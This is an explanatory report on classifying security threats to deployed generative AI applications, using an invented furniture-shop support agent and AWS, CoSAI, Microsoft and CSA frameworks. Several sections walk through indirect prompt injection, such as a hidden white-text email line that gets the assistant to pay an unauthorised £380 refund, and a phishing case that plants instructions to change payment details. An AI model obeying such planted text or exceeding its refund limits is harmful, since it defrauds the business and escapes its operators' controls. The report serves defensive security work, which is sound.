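# Classifying security threats to deployed generative AI applications

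## What is being classified: the application and the terms of security

A generative AI application is software that sends input to a generative model and uses the output. It includes the data, tools and interface around the model. Examples are customer service bots and coding assistants. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained to continue text and can often handle images or audio too. The model provider trains the model and supplies it to others. The deploying organisation puts the application into use and decides what data it can access and what actions it can take.

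Organisations that deploy generative AI applications use three kinds of classification to secure them. The first sets out who must secure which part. The second lists what can go wrong, and its main example is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. The third records what attackers do, step by step, and its main example is ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. People easily confuse entries from different kinds of classification, partly because words such as "threat" and "risk" have several official definitions.

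### A support assistant and its trust boundaries

In an invented example, an online furniture shop has a support assistant that answers customers by chat and email. The assistant uses a provider's model, which runs on the provider's computers. The shop's developers have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. One rule is that the assistant may refund damaged goods up to £100 and must pass anything larger to staff. Before the model answers, the application looks up relevant company documents and adds them to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant also has a refund tool. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can ask the application to run. Because the model chooses its actions and can carry out several in a row, the assistant counts as an agent.

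Many website chatbots already look up orders, update profiles and email customers a copy of the conversation (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*).

Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask for a refund on a £60 lamp, order 4471, that arrived broken. Handling the request involves crossing several trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties or components that the shop trusts differently.

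1. The email lands in the support mailbox. Anyone in the world can write to that address, so a stranger's text enters the shop's systems here.
2. The application looks up the order and searches the company documents for passages on damaged goods. Those passages cross into the context, which is everything the model reads for one response. This boundary matters most when people outside the support team, such as suppliers, can edit the documents.
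3. The application joins the system prompt, the tool description, the passages and the email into one context and sends it to the model provider. Customer data leaves the shop.
4. The provider sends back the model's output, a request to run the refund tool for order 4471 and £60. Text from a model that has just read a stranger's email passes into code that will act on it.
5. The application runs the tool with the shop's own credentials for the payment system, which no customer could call directly. Money moves.
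6. The tool's result goes back to the model, which writes a reply, and the application emails it to the customer. Information leaves the shop again.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a related term, the control sphere, as the resources and behaviours open to one actor, or to a group of actors under the same restrictions. According to the glossary, vulnerabilities can arise where software fails to enforce a sphere's boundary. In the shop, the model sits between the customer's sphere, which includes writing emails, and the application's sphere, which includes paying refunds.

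### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a different email complains about a lamp and also contains a line in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to refund order 5120 in full. Order 5120 is a £380 armchair that the sender received in good condition and means to keep. A member of staff would see only the complaint. The model receives the hidden line in the same stream of text as the shop's refund rules, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions and which are material to read. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the application will process later.

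Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes real examples of such emails, from research that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026. In one, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not quantify how widespread the campaign it analysed was.

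In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on the comparison between the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Developers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. An LLM has no equivalent place for a fix, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged attacker manipulates into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

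Developers label the parts of the context as system, user or tool text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer the source of a text more from how it sounds than from its label. In earlier measurements, reported in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), GPT-3.5 separated instructions and data better than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 is more capable.

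Models have since become much harder to fool. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July 2026 for attackers allowed up to fifteen attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against the most robust model from any other company, and 43.9% against one variant of GPT 5.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These gains matter for the furniture shop, and so does its choice of model. But a stranger with an email account can try more than fifteen times and loses almost nothing with each failure.

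Whether the rate can ever reach a guaranteed zero is a separate matter. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot while trusted and untrusted text go through the same processing. Part of the argument concerns guessing, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, which source it came from. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

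½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' representations lie. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap, so error disappears only with perfect separation. For single words the overlap is certain, since "refund" gets the same initial vector in the system prompt and in the email. For the deeper representations, which also reflect the surrounding text, the paper assumes some overlap and does not prove it. Nor does a nonzero error have to be a large one. The result is best read as a reason not to rest a guarantee on the model alone, and it exempts designs in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

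The single stream is also a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an experimental model that takes the system prompt and the user's input in separate streams and resists injection better without any security training. But even complete separation would not protect the shop from lies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance through the values it passes to a tool. This is how a customer who falsely reports a broken lamp gets £60.

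David C passes on the design rule that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the furniture shop's assistant would lose its refund tool, because it reads emails from customers, who cannot issue themselves refunds. It could only put refund requests in a queue for staff.

### The terms, applied to the assistant

| Term | Meaning | In the support assistant |
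|---|---|---|
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could damage the organisation or other people through its systems | Strangers may try to obtain refunds by email |
| Weakness | A type of flaw that can occur in many products | Mixing outside text into a prompt so that the model can take it for instructions |
| Vulnerability | A particular exploitable flaw in a particular product | Hidden text can trigger this assistant's refund tool, which pays any amount because the £100 limit exists only in the system prompt |
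| Technique | A way for an attacker to achieve an aim | Hiding instructions in an email |
| Incident | An occurrence that breaches security or is about to | On Tuesday the armchair email arrives and the assistant requests the refund |
| Harm | The damage that results | The shop loses £380 |
| Risk | How severe the damage would be, combined with how likely it is | The chance of such frauds over a year, taken with their cost |
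| Mitigation | A measure that prevents a technique from working or limits its effect | The tool's own code refuses any refund above £100 |

Official usage is looser than this. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, mostly defines the term as a weakness that someone could exploit, which blurs the difference between the two words. MITRE separates them, defining a weakness as a condition that can contribute to vulnerabilities and a vulnerability as the exploitable flaw that results. The distinction is useful for the shop because its vulnerability requires two weaknesses at once, the mixed prompt and a tool that does not check what it may pay. MITRE calls such a combination a composite, and removing either weakness eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The shop can do little about the mixed prompt, but it can add the missing check to the tool in an afternoon.

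The meanings of "threat" and "risk" also overlap. NIST's glossary entry *threat* collects more than twenty definitions from different publications. Most describe a circumstance or event, but one defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event. That is half of what NIST's glossary entry *risk* typically describes, which is a function of adverse impact and likelihood. Risk can therefore change while the software stays the same. If someone posts the white-text trick on a fraud forum, the shop's risk rises even though its vulnerability is unchanged.

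An incident need not involve harm. If the bank blocks the £380 payment, the shop has still had an incident, even though it has lost nothing. An armchair email that the model ignores is harder to classify. NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* includes one definition that covers events which "actually or imminently" jeopardise a system and another that covers events which do so "actually or potentially". The ignored email probably counts under the second definition, and a shop that adopted that definition could report many times more incidents than a competitor that received the same emails.

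NIST's glossary gives two definitions of *mitigation*, one of which is a temporary reduction in a vulnerability's impact or in the likelihood that it will be exploited. That definition is too narrow here because a mitigation can be permanent. For example, a permanent limit in the refund tool's code can cap each fraudulent refund at £100, even though the model remains as easy to fool as before.

### Four older systems

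The classifications for AI follow models that security teams already knew. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives an identifier to a specific vulnerability in a specific product once it is public. For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. If the furniture shop finds its own flaw and repairs it without disclosing it, there doesn't have to be a CVE record.

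CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is MITRE's community-developed list of weakness types, and MITRE now groups weaknesses in AI products in a separate view. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists the GitLab flaw under the entry for prompts that fail to separate user input from developers' instructions. By November 2026, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under that entry. MITRE's *CWE-1427* treats this weakness as a subtype of command injection and rates cleaning user input as a highly effective remedy, which is hard to reconcile with David C's argument. Its worked example is an application that accepts two CWE numbers and explains the difference between them. An attacker adds a request for a poem, and the developer stops this by rejecting anything that is not a CWE number. That works because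 valid input has a fixed form, which a complaint about a lamp does not. MITRE also cautions that indirect prompt injection may belong under a different entry.

The OWASP Top 10 for web applications is a short list of broad security risks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) explains that OWASP names high-level risks, while CWE names their root causes. One OWASP category, such as injection, can therefore cover many CWE entries. OWASP's LLM list uses the same format for applications built on large language models.

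MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' behaviour by tactic, which is an attacker's aim at one stage of an operation, and by technique, which is a way of achieving that aim. For example, gaining a first foothold in a network is a tactic, and phishing is a technique for it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) traces ATLAS to this scheme, and Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, describes ATLAS as the narrower complement to ATT&CK. Kiribuchi and colleagues also observe that the OWASP list for LLMs is not intended to categorise tactics and techniques, so ATLAS and the OWASP list cannot replace each other.

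### Three questions about one event

After Tuesday's fraud, the shop's managers ask who must secure each part involved. The refund tool belongs to the shop, whichever model the application uses, so the shop must name an accountable party, the one person or organisation that answers for the tool. The provider is mainly responsible for the model's resistance to hidden instructions. The developers ask what went wrong so that they can look for the same problem elsewhere, and the OWASP list gives them two headings, prompt injection and excessive agency. The security team asks what the attacker did. The attacker wrote the hidden line, delivered it by email and got the model to call the refund tool. The team can file the central step under the ATLAS entry for LLM prompt injection.

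None of these answers determines the others. If the hidden line had asked for another customer's address, the attacker's technique would have been the same, but the developers would be reading about sensitive information disclosure and the managers would be looking for whoever is responsible for customer records. If a thief had paid out the £380 by logging in to the staff refund screen with a stolen password, the loss would have been the same, but the flaw would have been in the login, which the web Top 10 covers and the LLM list was not written for.

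## Scope: classifying a deployment by how much of it the organisation controls

The question of who must secure which part arose before generative AI, when companies began renting computing capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The usual answer is the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there.

### How the split moves in the cloud

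A customer that rents bare infrastructure has the most to do. On EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, the customer updates the operating system, secures the applications and configures the firewall, while AWS looks after the hardware and the buildings, according to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*. On a platform service such as the database DynamoDB, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions. With finished software, such as a hosted helpdesk, the supplier runs the whole application. The customer is then responsible only for its data, settings and user accounts, which includes disabling the accounts of dismissed employees.

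Some duties are shared in the sense that AWS and the customer each do their own part of the same kind of work. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating systems and applications. Neither party's work makes up for a gap in the other's.

This division is harder to apply to generative models. The furniture shop's model runs on the provider's computers, but its behaviour depends on the shop's system prompt, the shop's documents and whatever a stranger has written in an email.

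### Five scopes of ownership

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes, from least to most ownership of the model and its data.

| Scope | Arrangement | AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer application | Staff use a public AI service on the terms any consumer gets | An employee asks a chatbot for marketing ideas |
| 2. Enterprise application | The organisation buys business software with AI features, under an agreement with the supplier | A scheduling application helps to draft meeting agendas |
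| 3. Pre-trained model | The organisation builds its own application on another company's model | A support chatbot looks up the company's data |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | The organisation trains another company's model further on its own data | A model with added medical expertise summarises patient records |
| 5. Self-trained model | The organisation trains a model from scratch | A company builds a model for super slow-motion video |

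At Scope 1, the organisation controls only the data its staff send to the application. It can block the application's website or inspect traffic for sensitive material, but AWS's *Securing generative AI* points out that staff can get round these measures by using a home network or an unmanaged device. Protecting the data therefore depends heavily on training staff.

Scope 2 adds a contract with the supplier, and the organisation has to find out whether the supplier trains models on the organisation's data or passes it to other companies. It should also ask for independent audit reports. It must set up roles in the software so that, for example, account managers can generate emails only about their own customers. A paid service on consumer terms stays in Scope 1. Moving to Scope 2 brings better terms but no more ownership of the model, and AWS draws the same data flow diagram for both scopes.

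The step to Scope 3 is probably the largest, because the organisation now writes the application and decides what data the model receives and what its output can do. AWS advises developers to assume that prompt injection can succeed and that users can see the entire prompt. If a chatbot retrieves a customer record that includes an internal fraud score, for example, instructing the model not to reveal the score is weak protection. The safe course is to remove the score before the record reaches the model.

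AWS also recommends that the application pass the customer's identity to every system it calls, so that a customer who claims to be someone else can still see only their own orders. In the furniture shop, this would protect other people's addresses. Checking who placed the order would not have stopped the armchair fraud, though, because the sender had ordered the armchair. The refund tool would also have to check whether that customer may trigger that refund.

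Scope 3 applies whether the organisation calls a model on the provider's computers or runs it on its own infrastructure. Whoever hosts the model should check that its files are genuine and scan them for vulnerabilities.

At Scope 4, the organisation is also responsible for its fine-tuning data and the resulting model. Nobody can delete a single record from a fine-tuned model, so a customer's request for erasure may mean repeating the fine-tuning without that record. The organisation also can't restrict parts of what the model has learned to certain users, so AWS advises giving the whole model the same classification as its most sensitive training data.

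An organisation at Scope 5 takes on everything the model provider does in the lower scopes, including collecting and cleaning the training data, filtering harmful content and meeting a model developer's legal obligations. AWS expects few organisations to do this.

AWS crosses the five scopes with five disciplines. The work within each discipline changes most between buying an application and building one.

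| Discipline | When buying (Scopes 1 and 2) | When building (Scopes 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and compliance | Decide which data staff may send to the supplier | Classify the data that the application or model will use |
| Legal and privacy | Read the supplier's terms | Read both the service's and the model provider's terms, or write terms for one's own model at Scope 5 |
| Risk management | Assess the supplier | Work out how attackers could misuse the application |
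| Controls | Restrict uploads and configure user roles | Check users' permissions before data enters the context |
| Resilience | Decide whether the supplier's availability is good enough | Design for slow responses, usage limits and outages |

### Power as a second axis

An organisation can own very little of a model and still give it a lot of power. The furniture shop, for example, owns no part of its model, but the model can move the shop's money. AWS addressed this in late 2025 by adding a second matrix for agents. According to AWS (2026), the original matrix defines security scope for different use cases, and the newer one defines how much autonomy and agency an agent has.

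In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS defines agency as the range of actions a system may take, and autonomy as how far it can decide and act without human intervention. The matrix has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an assistant that arranges meetings:

1. No agency: a person asks for suitable times, and the agent reads the calendars and suggests some. The person makes the booking.
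2. Prescribed agency: the agent prepares the invitation but sends it only after the person approves.
3. Supervised agency: the person asks for a meeting, and the agent picks a time and books it without further approval.
4. Full agency: the agent sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a session on Friday, and books it without anyone asking.

Both matrices number their scopes from 1, so it is clearer to speak of an ownership scope and an agent scope.

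AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* recommends more controls as the agent scope increases. It considers basic user authentication and read-only accounts sufficient for a read-only agent. An agent that acts without approval needs its own identity, continuous monitoring and an off switch. As autonomy rises, people approve fewer individual actions but spend more time auditing the agent and testing its controls.

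A weakness of the agent matrix is that agency and autonomy always rise together, from none to limited, high and full. AWS notes that an agent could have wide powers and still need approval for every action, but no scope describes that agent. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) gives the opposite case, a fraud detector that watches payments around the clock and starts its own investigations but can only read data and raise alerts. It fits agent scope 1 by its powers but agent scope 4 by its independence.

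Huang also objects to the name "no agency", since an agent that can only read still chooses what to look up and can leak what it finds. Huang instead proposes a grid of access type (read, write or both) against three levels of independence, and the fraud detector fits easily into it. Huang's risk score, which multiplies the two positions (each numbered from 1 to 3), is less convincing. The fraud detector scores 3, the same as an agent that can read and write but needs approval for most or all decisions, and nothing in the method shows that these risks are equal.

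### Placing the support assistant

The furniture shop's assistant is in scope 3 on the ownership axis. It is almost identical to AWS's example, a support chatbot that uses retrieval and a provider's model.

The assistant is harder to place on the agent axis. When a customer asks for £60 back for a lamp, it issues the refund without anyone's approval, which points to agent scope 3. AWS describes that scope as human-initiated, but in its examples the request comes from a colleague. Anyone who can send an email can make a request to the shop's assistant, so human initiation gives little protection. The assistant arguably belongs in agent scope 4, since no member of staff starts the process and each incoming email acts as a trigger.

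For security purposes, refunds above £100 are also in agent scope 3, because the scope depends on what the code permits. The rule that the assistant must pass these refunds to staff would put them in agent scope 2, but the refund tool does not enforce it, so the £380 armchair refund went through.

Suppose the shop changes the code so that staff must approve every refund. Two further changes, each made separately to this safer version, move the assistant along different axes.

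| Version of the assistant | Ownership scope | Agent scope | New work for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every refund | 3 | 2 | Secure the approval step and keep a record of decisions |
| The shop fine-tunes the model on old support emails | 4 | 2 | Remove personal data from the emails and control access to the resulting model |
| Refunds no longer need approval | 3 | 3 | Limit amounts in code, monitor payments and be able to stop the agent |

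Fine-tuning creates a new way to leak customers' data but gives the assistant no new power over money. Dropping approval has the opposite effect.

Neither axis measures how much money is at stake. At a conference panel reported in Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, asked whether a company would let a support agent make refunds of up to $100 or $200 alone. If the shop raised its refund limit from £100 to £1,000, both scopes would stay the same, but the most it could lose on one fraudulent refund would rise tenfold.

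AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that the approval step can also fail, because reviewers with too many requests start approving by reflex. It recommends having people decide financial transactions at first, recording how often the agent's recommendations are right, and then widening its autonomy one type of operation at a time. The shop could let the assistant issue refunds for broken lamps without approval while staff still approve refunds for armchairs. The same assistant would then have a different agent scope for each operation.

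### Cases that fit badly

A deployment can change scope without the organisation deploying anything, because a supplier can add an AI feature to software that a company already uses. The feature seems to belong in ownership scope 2, but the existing contract may not cover it, and AWS advises customers to check. Without terms for the AI feature, the company is closer to scope 1, even though it has a contract for everything else. Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* reports a warning from the security vendor Zscaler that such features are often active by default.

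In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled writing tools and virtual assistants on lawmakers' work devices, according to OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), which records no actual harm. Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* reports that security checks had found some features sending data off the device, and that the change left third-party apps mostly unaffected. The Parliament needed to know where the data went, which it could not have learned from a scope number alone.

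An employee's private chatbot account is in ownership scope 1, even if the employer has an enterprise agreement for the same product. Using private accounts for AI services is common. Verizon's 2026 breach report found that 67% of users used AI services on company devices through non-corporate accounts, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The security company Netskope has a lower figure of 47% for personal accounts and applications, down from 78% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks*.

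Scope 1 use can be authorised. Coyer reports in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* that the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA used ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the agency's block. Uploads of sensitive contracting documents still set off security warnings. An application can be powerful even if the organisation owns little of it. Rowe also covers a survey for the security company BlackFog, in which about half of employees admitted connecting AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. A private account with access to a work mailbox may be able to do more damage than an approved chatbot that only answers questions.

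Some products mix scopes. The furniture shop's helpdesk software might summarise incoming emails (ownership scope 2), while a model fine-tuned on old complaints sorts them (scope 4) and the support assistant answers them (scope 3). Labelling the whole product scope 4 would focus the review on the training data, and the shop could overlook the need to check the helpdesk contract. Classifying each component separately and then examining what passes between them works better. For example, the helpdesk's summary might carry an attacker's hidden instruction into the assistant's context.

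### The vendor's interest

AWS sells the computing, model access and security products that its guidance recommends. The scope definitions mostly work with any supplier, but the advice attached to them is less neutral. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* argues for running agents on AWS by comparing it with running them on a user's laptop. A rival cloud would be a fairer comparison. AWS also notes that OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI refer to its matrices, but Matt Saner, who co-wrote the agent matrix, has roles in both organisations, so these references are not entirely independent endorsements.

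The categories also change with the vendor's strategy. A newer framework from AWS sorts AI by whether it answers questions, connects to company data or takes actions, and lists AWS products for each use. AWS's latest scheme, "Trust in Depth", uses the headings Scope, Know, Bound and Observe, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). An organisation that records only "scope 3" may find the label hard to interpret in a few years. It would do better to record the facts behind the label, such as who runs the model, what data it receives and which actions need approval.

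Organisations can also write their own categories. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) reports that the bank Bradesco sorts AI projects by whether they involve personal data, run live or in batches, and need a human in the loop. The criteria do not include who owns the model. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls, so the bank accounts for sensitive data directly, which neither AWS scale does.

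A scope number also creates no obligations. The contract determines what a supplier owes its customer, and other schemes, such as Microsoft's model and the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, are meant to name an accountable party for each component. Most organisations have several suppliers to consider, since only 8% use a single cloud provider, according to research in TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025). In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether those controls work. The furniture shop could start by emailing its own assistant a complaint with a hidden refund request and checking whether the tool pays the refund.

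## Accountability: assigning each component to one party

After the armchair fraud, the furniture shop knows that its assistant is in ownership scope 3, but the scope doesn't determine who must fix what. The model provider can blame the refund tool, which had no limit in its code. The shop's developers can reply that the model should have ignored the hidden line. In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a framework meant to settle such arguments in advance by giving every component exactly one accountable party.

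### Answering for work, doing it and paying for it

A party is accountable for a component if it must answer for the component's condition. It is responsible, in the narrow sense, if it does the work. It is liable if a court or tribunal can order it to pay. Suppose a freelancer writes the shop's refund tool and the head of payments approves it. The freelancer is responsible for the code and the head of payments is accountable for the tool. If the tool leaks customers' bank details, the customers will probably bring claims against the shop.

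Project managers often record the first two relationships in a RACI chart, which marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) contains similar charts but replaces the last two labels with "support" and "not involved". For identity and access management, the platform provider is responsible and the deploying organisation is accountable. This means the provider runs the login service, but the organisation is answerable if a dismissed employee can still log in.

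The framework does not consistently distinguish "accountable" from "responsible". In one sentence, it describes itself as both an accountability framework and an answer to who is responsible. Its chart for application design makes the developer accountable and the deploying organisation responsible. Taken literally, this would mean that a company that buys a finished chatbot does the design work. The lists of specific tasks are a more reliable guide than the labels.

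Liability is outside the framework. The coalition leaves penalties and compensation to the law, to contracts and to each organisation's own policies.

### Five layers and eight roles

Earlier shared responsibility models for AI had three layers. The Coalition for Secure AI has five, and it attaches eight roles to them.

| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policy, regulation and everyday use | AI system governance; AI system users | Managers decide what the assistant may refund |
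| AI Information | Data for training, retrieval and use | Data provider | Staff and suppliers write the documents that the assistant looks up |
| AI Application | The software around the model | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | Developers write the system prompt and the refund tool |
| AI Platform | The services that run the model | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider | The provider's computers run the model |
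| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | The provider trains the model |

An agentic platform provider supplies the software in which an agent plans its steps and calls tools, so the role appears in two layers. Model serving means running the model securely and protecting its interface. The platform provider supplies the computing resources the model runs on.

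One organisation can hold several roles. The shop governs the assistant, develops it and supplies most of its data, so writing "the shop" beside a component isn't precise enough. The coalition's implementation plan suggests a committee with a lead for each layer, such as a lawyer or compliance officer for the first and a supplier manager for the fifth.

The central rule has two versions, one accountable party per component and one per activity. The refund tool is a single component, but it involves three activities: deciding the refund limit, writing it into the code, and watching the payments. The first version would make one party accountable for all three. The second would let the finance department set the limit and the developers enforce it, which is closer to how companies work.

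### Software, platforms and infrastructure

The layers are the same whatever an organisation buys, but its share of the work varies. As in cloud computing, that share is smallest for finished software, larger for platforms and largest for infrastructure. The framework's appendix lists the customer's tasks, which are summarised below.

| Layer | Finished software | Platform | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
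| Business and usage | Set policies and train users | Handle all governance and compliance | Handle all governance and compliance |
| Information | Classify data and set privacy policies | Also manage any training data | Manage all data, while the provider keeps customers' data apart |
| Application | Configure it and set business rules | Design, build and secure it | Design, build and secure it |
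| Platform | Set usage limits | Choose a model and decide on fine-tuning | Run the operating system, the model, the guardrails and the monitoring |
| Model | No tasks | Evaluate models and suppliers | Obtain, license and deploy the model, and make it safe |

The furniture shop is in the platform column because it builds its own application on a model that the provider runs. If it switched to a ready-made support chatbot, the supplier would take over the design of the refund tool, but the shop would still have to decide how much the chatbot may refund.

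The Coalition for Secure AI also covers platforms built for agents, where the customer defines what the agent may do and chooses its tools, and the provider supplies the connectors and the means of stopping the agent. For outside AI services that staff use at work, including unapproved ones, the employer is accountable for the rules and for detecting breaches, and the service provider for data governance.

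The summary matrix in the main text is harder to use than these task lists because two of its labels contradict each other. It marks the provider's side of every layer "provider-managed" under all the service models. Under the infrastructure model, it also marks every layer "customer-owned", which its legend defines as the customer having full accountability and the provider offering no default controls.

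Accountability also depends on an agent's autonomy, which the framework grades from L0 to L5. At L0 and L1, where people start every action, the user or the organisation is accountable. At L2 and L3, accountability shifts to the application developer, who has to build the approval step or the guardrails. At L4 and L5, the developer shares accountability with the agentic platform provider, and the organisation remains accountable for the agent's operating limits. An assistant that pays small refunds alone and refers exceptions to staff is roughly at L4. A company could therefore drop its approval step and, under the framework, make a supplier partly accountable, even though the supplier had no say in the decision. Few suppliers would accept that without a contract, and the coalition explicitly recommends such clauses only for L5.

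### A chatbot exposes personal data

The framework's own worked case is a prompt injection attack on a customer-facing chatbot. The attack gets past the guardrails, which are the filters and rules around the model, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The Coalition for Secure AI divides the accountability among four parties:

- The model provider answers for how easily the base model gives in to prompt injection. It also has to document known weaknesses in the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a model.
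- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping different customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the validation of input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, for deciding which of it the chatbot could reach and for having a plan for incidents.

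In the furniture shop, the equivalent attack would be an email with a hidden line asking for the address on someone else's order. A more robust model might ignore the line. Isolation between the provider's customers would not help, because the address is in the shop's own records. It is the developers' job to restrict the order lookup to the sender's own orders, as AWS advises. The managers could also decide that the assistant doesn't need to see addresses.

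An appendix extends the case to the question of who is responsible for the state of each kind of text that reaches the model. "Customer" here means the organisation that buys the service.

| Text | Infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
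| Prompts for planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agentic platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

By this table, the shop is responsible for the hidden line in the email, although a stranger wrote it. That is reasonable if it means the shop must decide what happens to incoming email before the model reads it. If the attacker had instead planted the line in a supplier's product sheet, the text would have arrived as a retrieved document, and the table lists responsibility for those on a platform only as "shared". The coalition's own example therefore breaks its rule of one accountable party at one of the places where an attacker can get in. The shop would have to assign responsibility for the documents itself, most sensibly to whoever controls the right to edit them.

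The platform column has another gap. It assigns tool-calling prompts to an agentic platform provider, but the shop has no such provider if its own developers wrote the code that connects the model to the refund tool. The table doesn't mention that the developers are then responsible for those prompts.

### Where Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance draw the lines

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: platform, application and usage. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. The platform layer includes both the model and the computers that run it, so a company that trains a model but leaves the hosting to others has no separate place. Microsoft's diagram puts data security and governance under usage, whereas CoSAI gives data its own layer.

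Microsoft calls for one safety system that protects the platform by filtering harmful inputs and outputs, and another that protects the application by inspecting what goes into the prompt and the traffic with plugins and data sources. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training text, nevertheless lists prompt injection among the risks that the customer typically handles, through input validation, access controls and monitoring. It also says that the customer always remains accountable for its data, identities, devices and use of the technology.

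Microsoft also recommends that organisations start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because these leave the customer with the least to secure. The advice is sound for a company with few specialists, but it also serves Microsoft's commercial interests. CoSAI's framework raises a similar concern, because it sets out what model and cloud providers are accountable for, and people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed it.

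The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes security guidance for cloud computing, starts from controls. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with separate guidance for each type of organisation. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles:

- A model provider develops, trains and distributes models.
- An orchestrated service provider offers the platform that connects and governs models.
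- An application provider builds applications for end users.
- An AI customer uses the resulting services.
- A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure.

The furniture shop is both an application provider, because it built the assistant, and an AI customer, because it buys access to the model.

Control AIS-15 shows how the guidance varies by role. It calls for mechanisms that let the model clearly distinguish users' instructions from data and from system instructions. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends marking the boundaries between types of text inside the model's input pipeline. The Cloud Security Alliance asks orchestration platforms to keep such tags intact as text passes between components, and asks application providers to tag users' input in the interface and put it into standard templates. It gives customers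 the lighter task of checking the providers' mechanisms, through audits or requests for documentation, and assessing the remaining risk before they adopt a product.

Even if all of them did this work exactly as required, the attack could still succeed, because models do not reliably follow such labels. Nobody can therefore guarantee the result that AIS-15 requires yet.

| Question | Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft | Cloud Security Alliance |
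|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the model belong? | In a layer of its own | In the platform layer | With the model provider, one of five roles |
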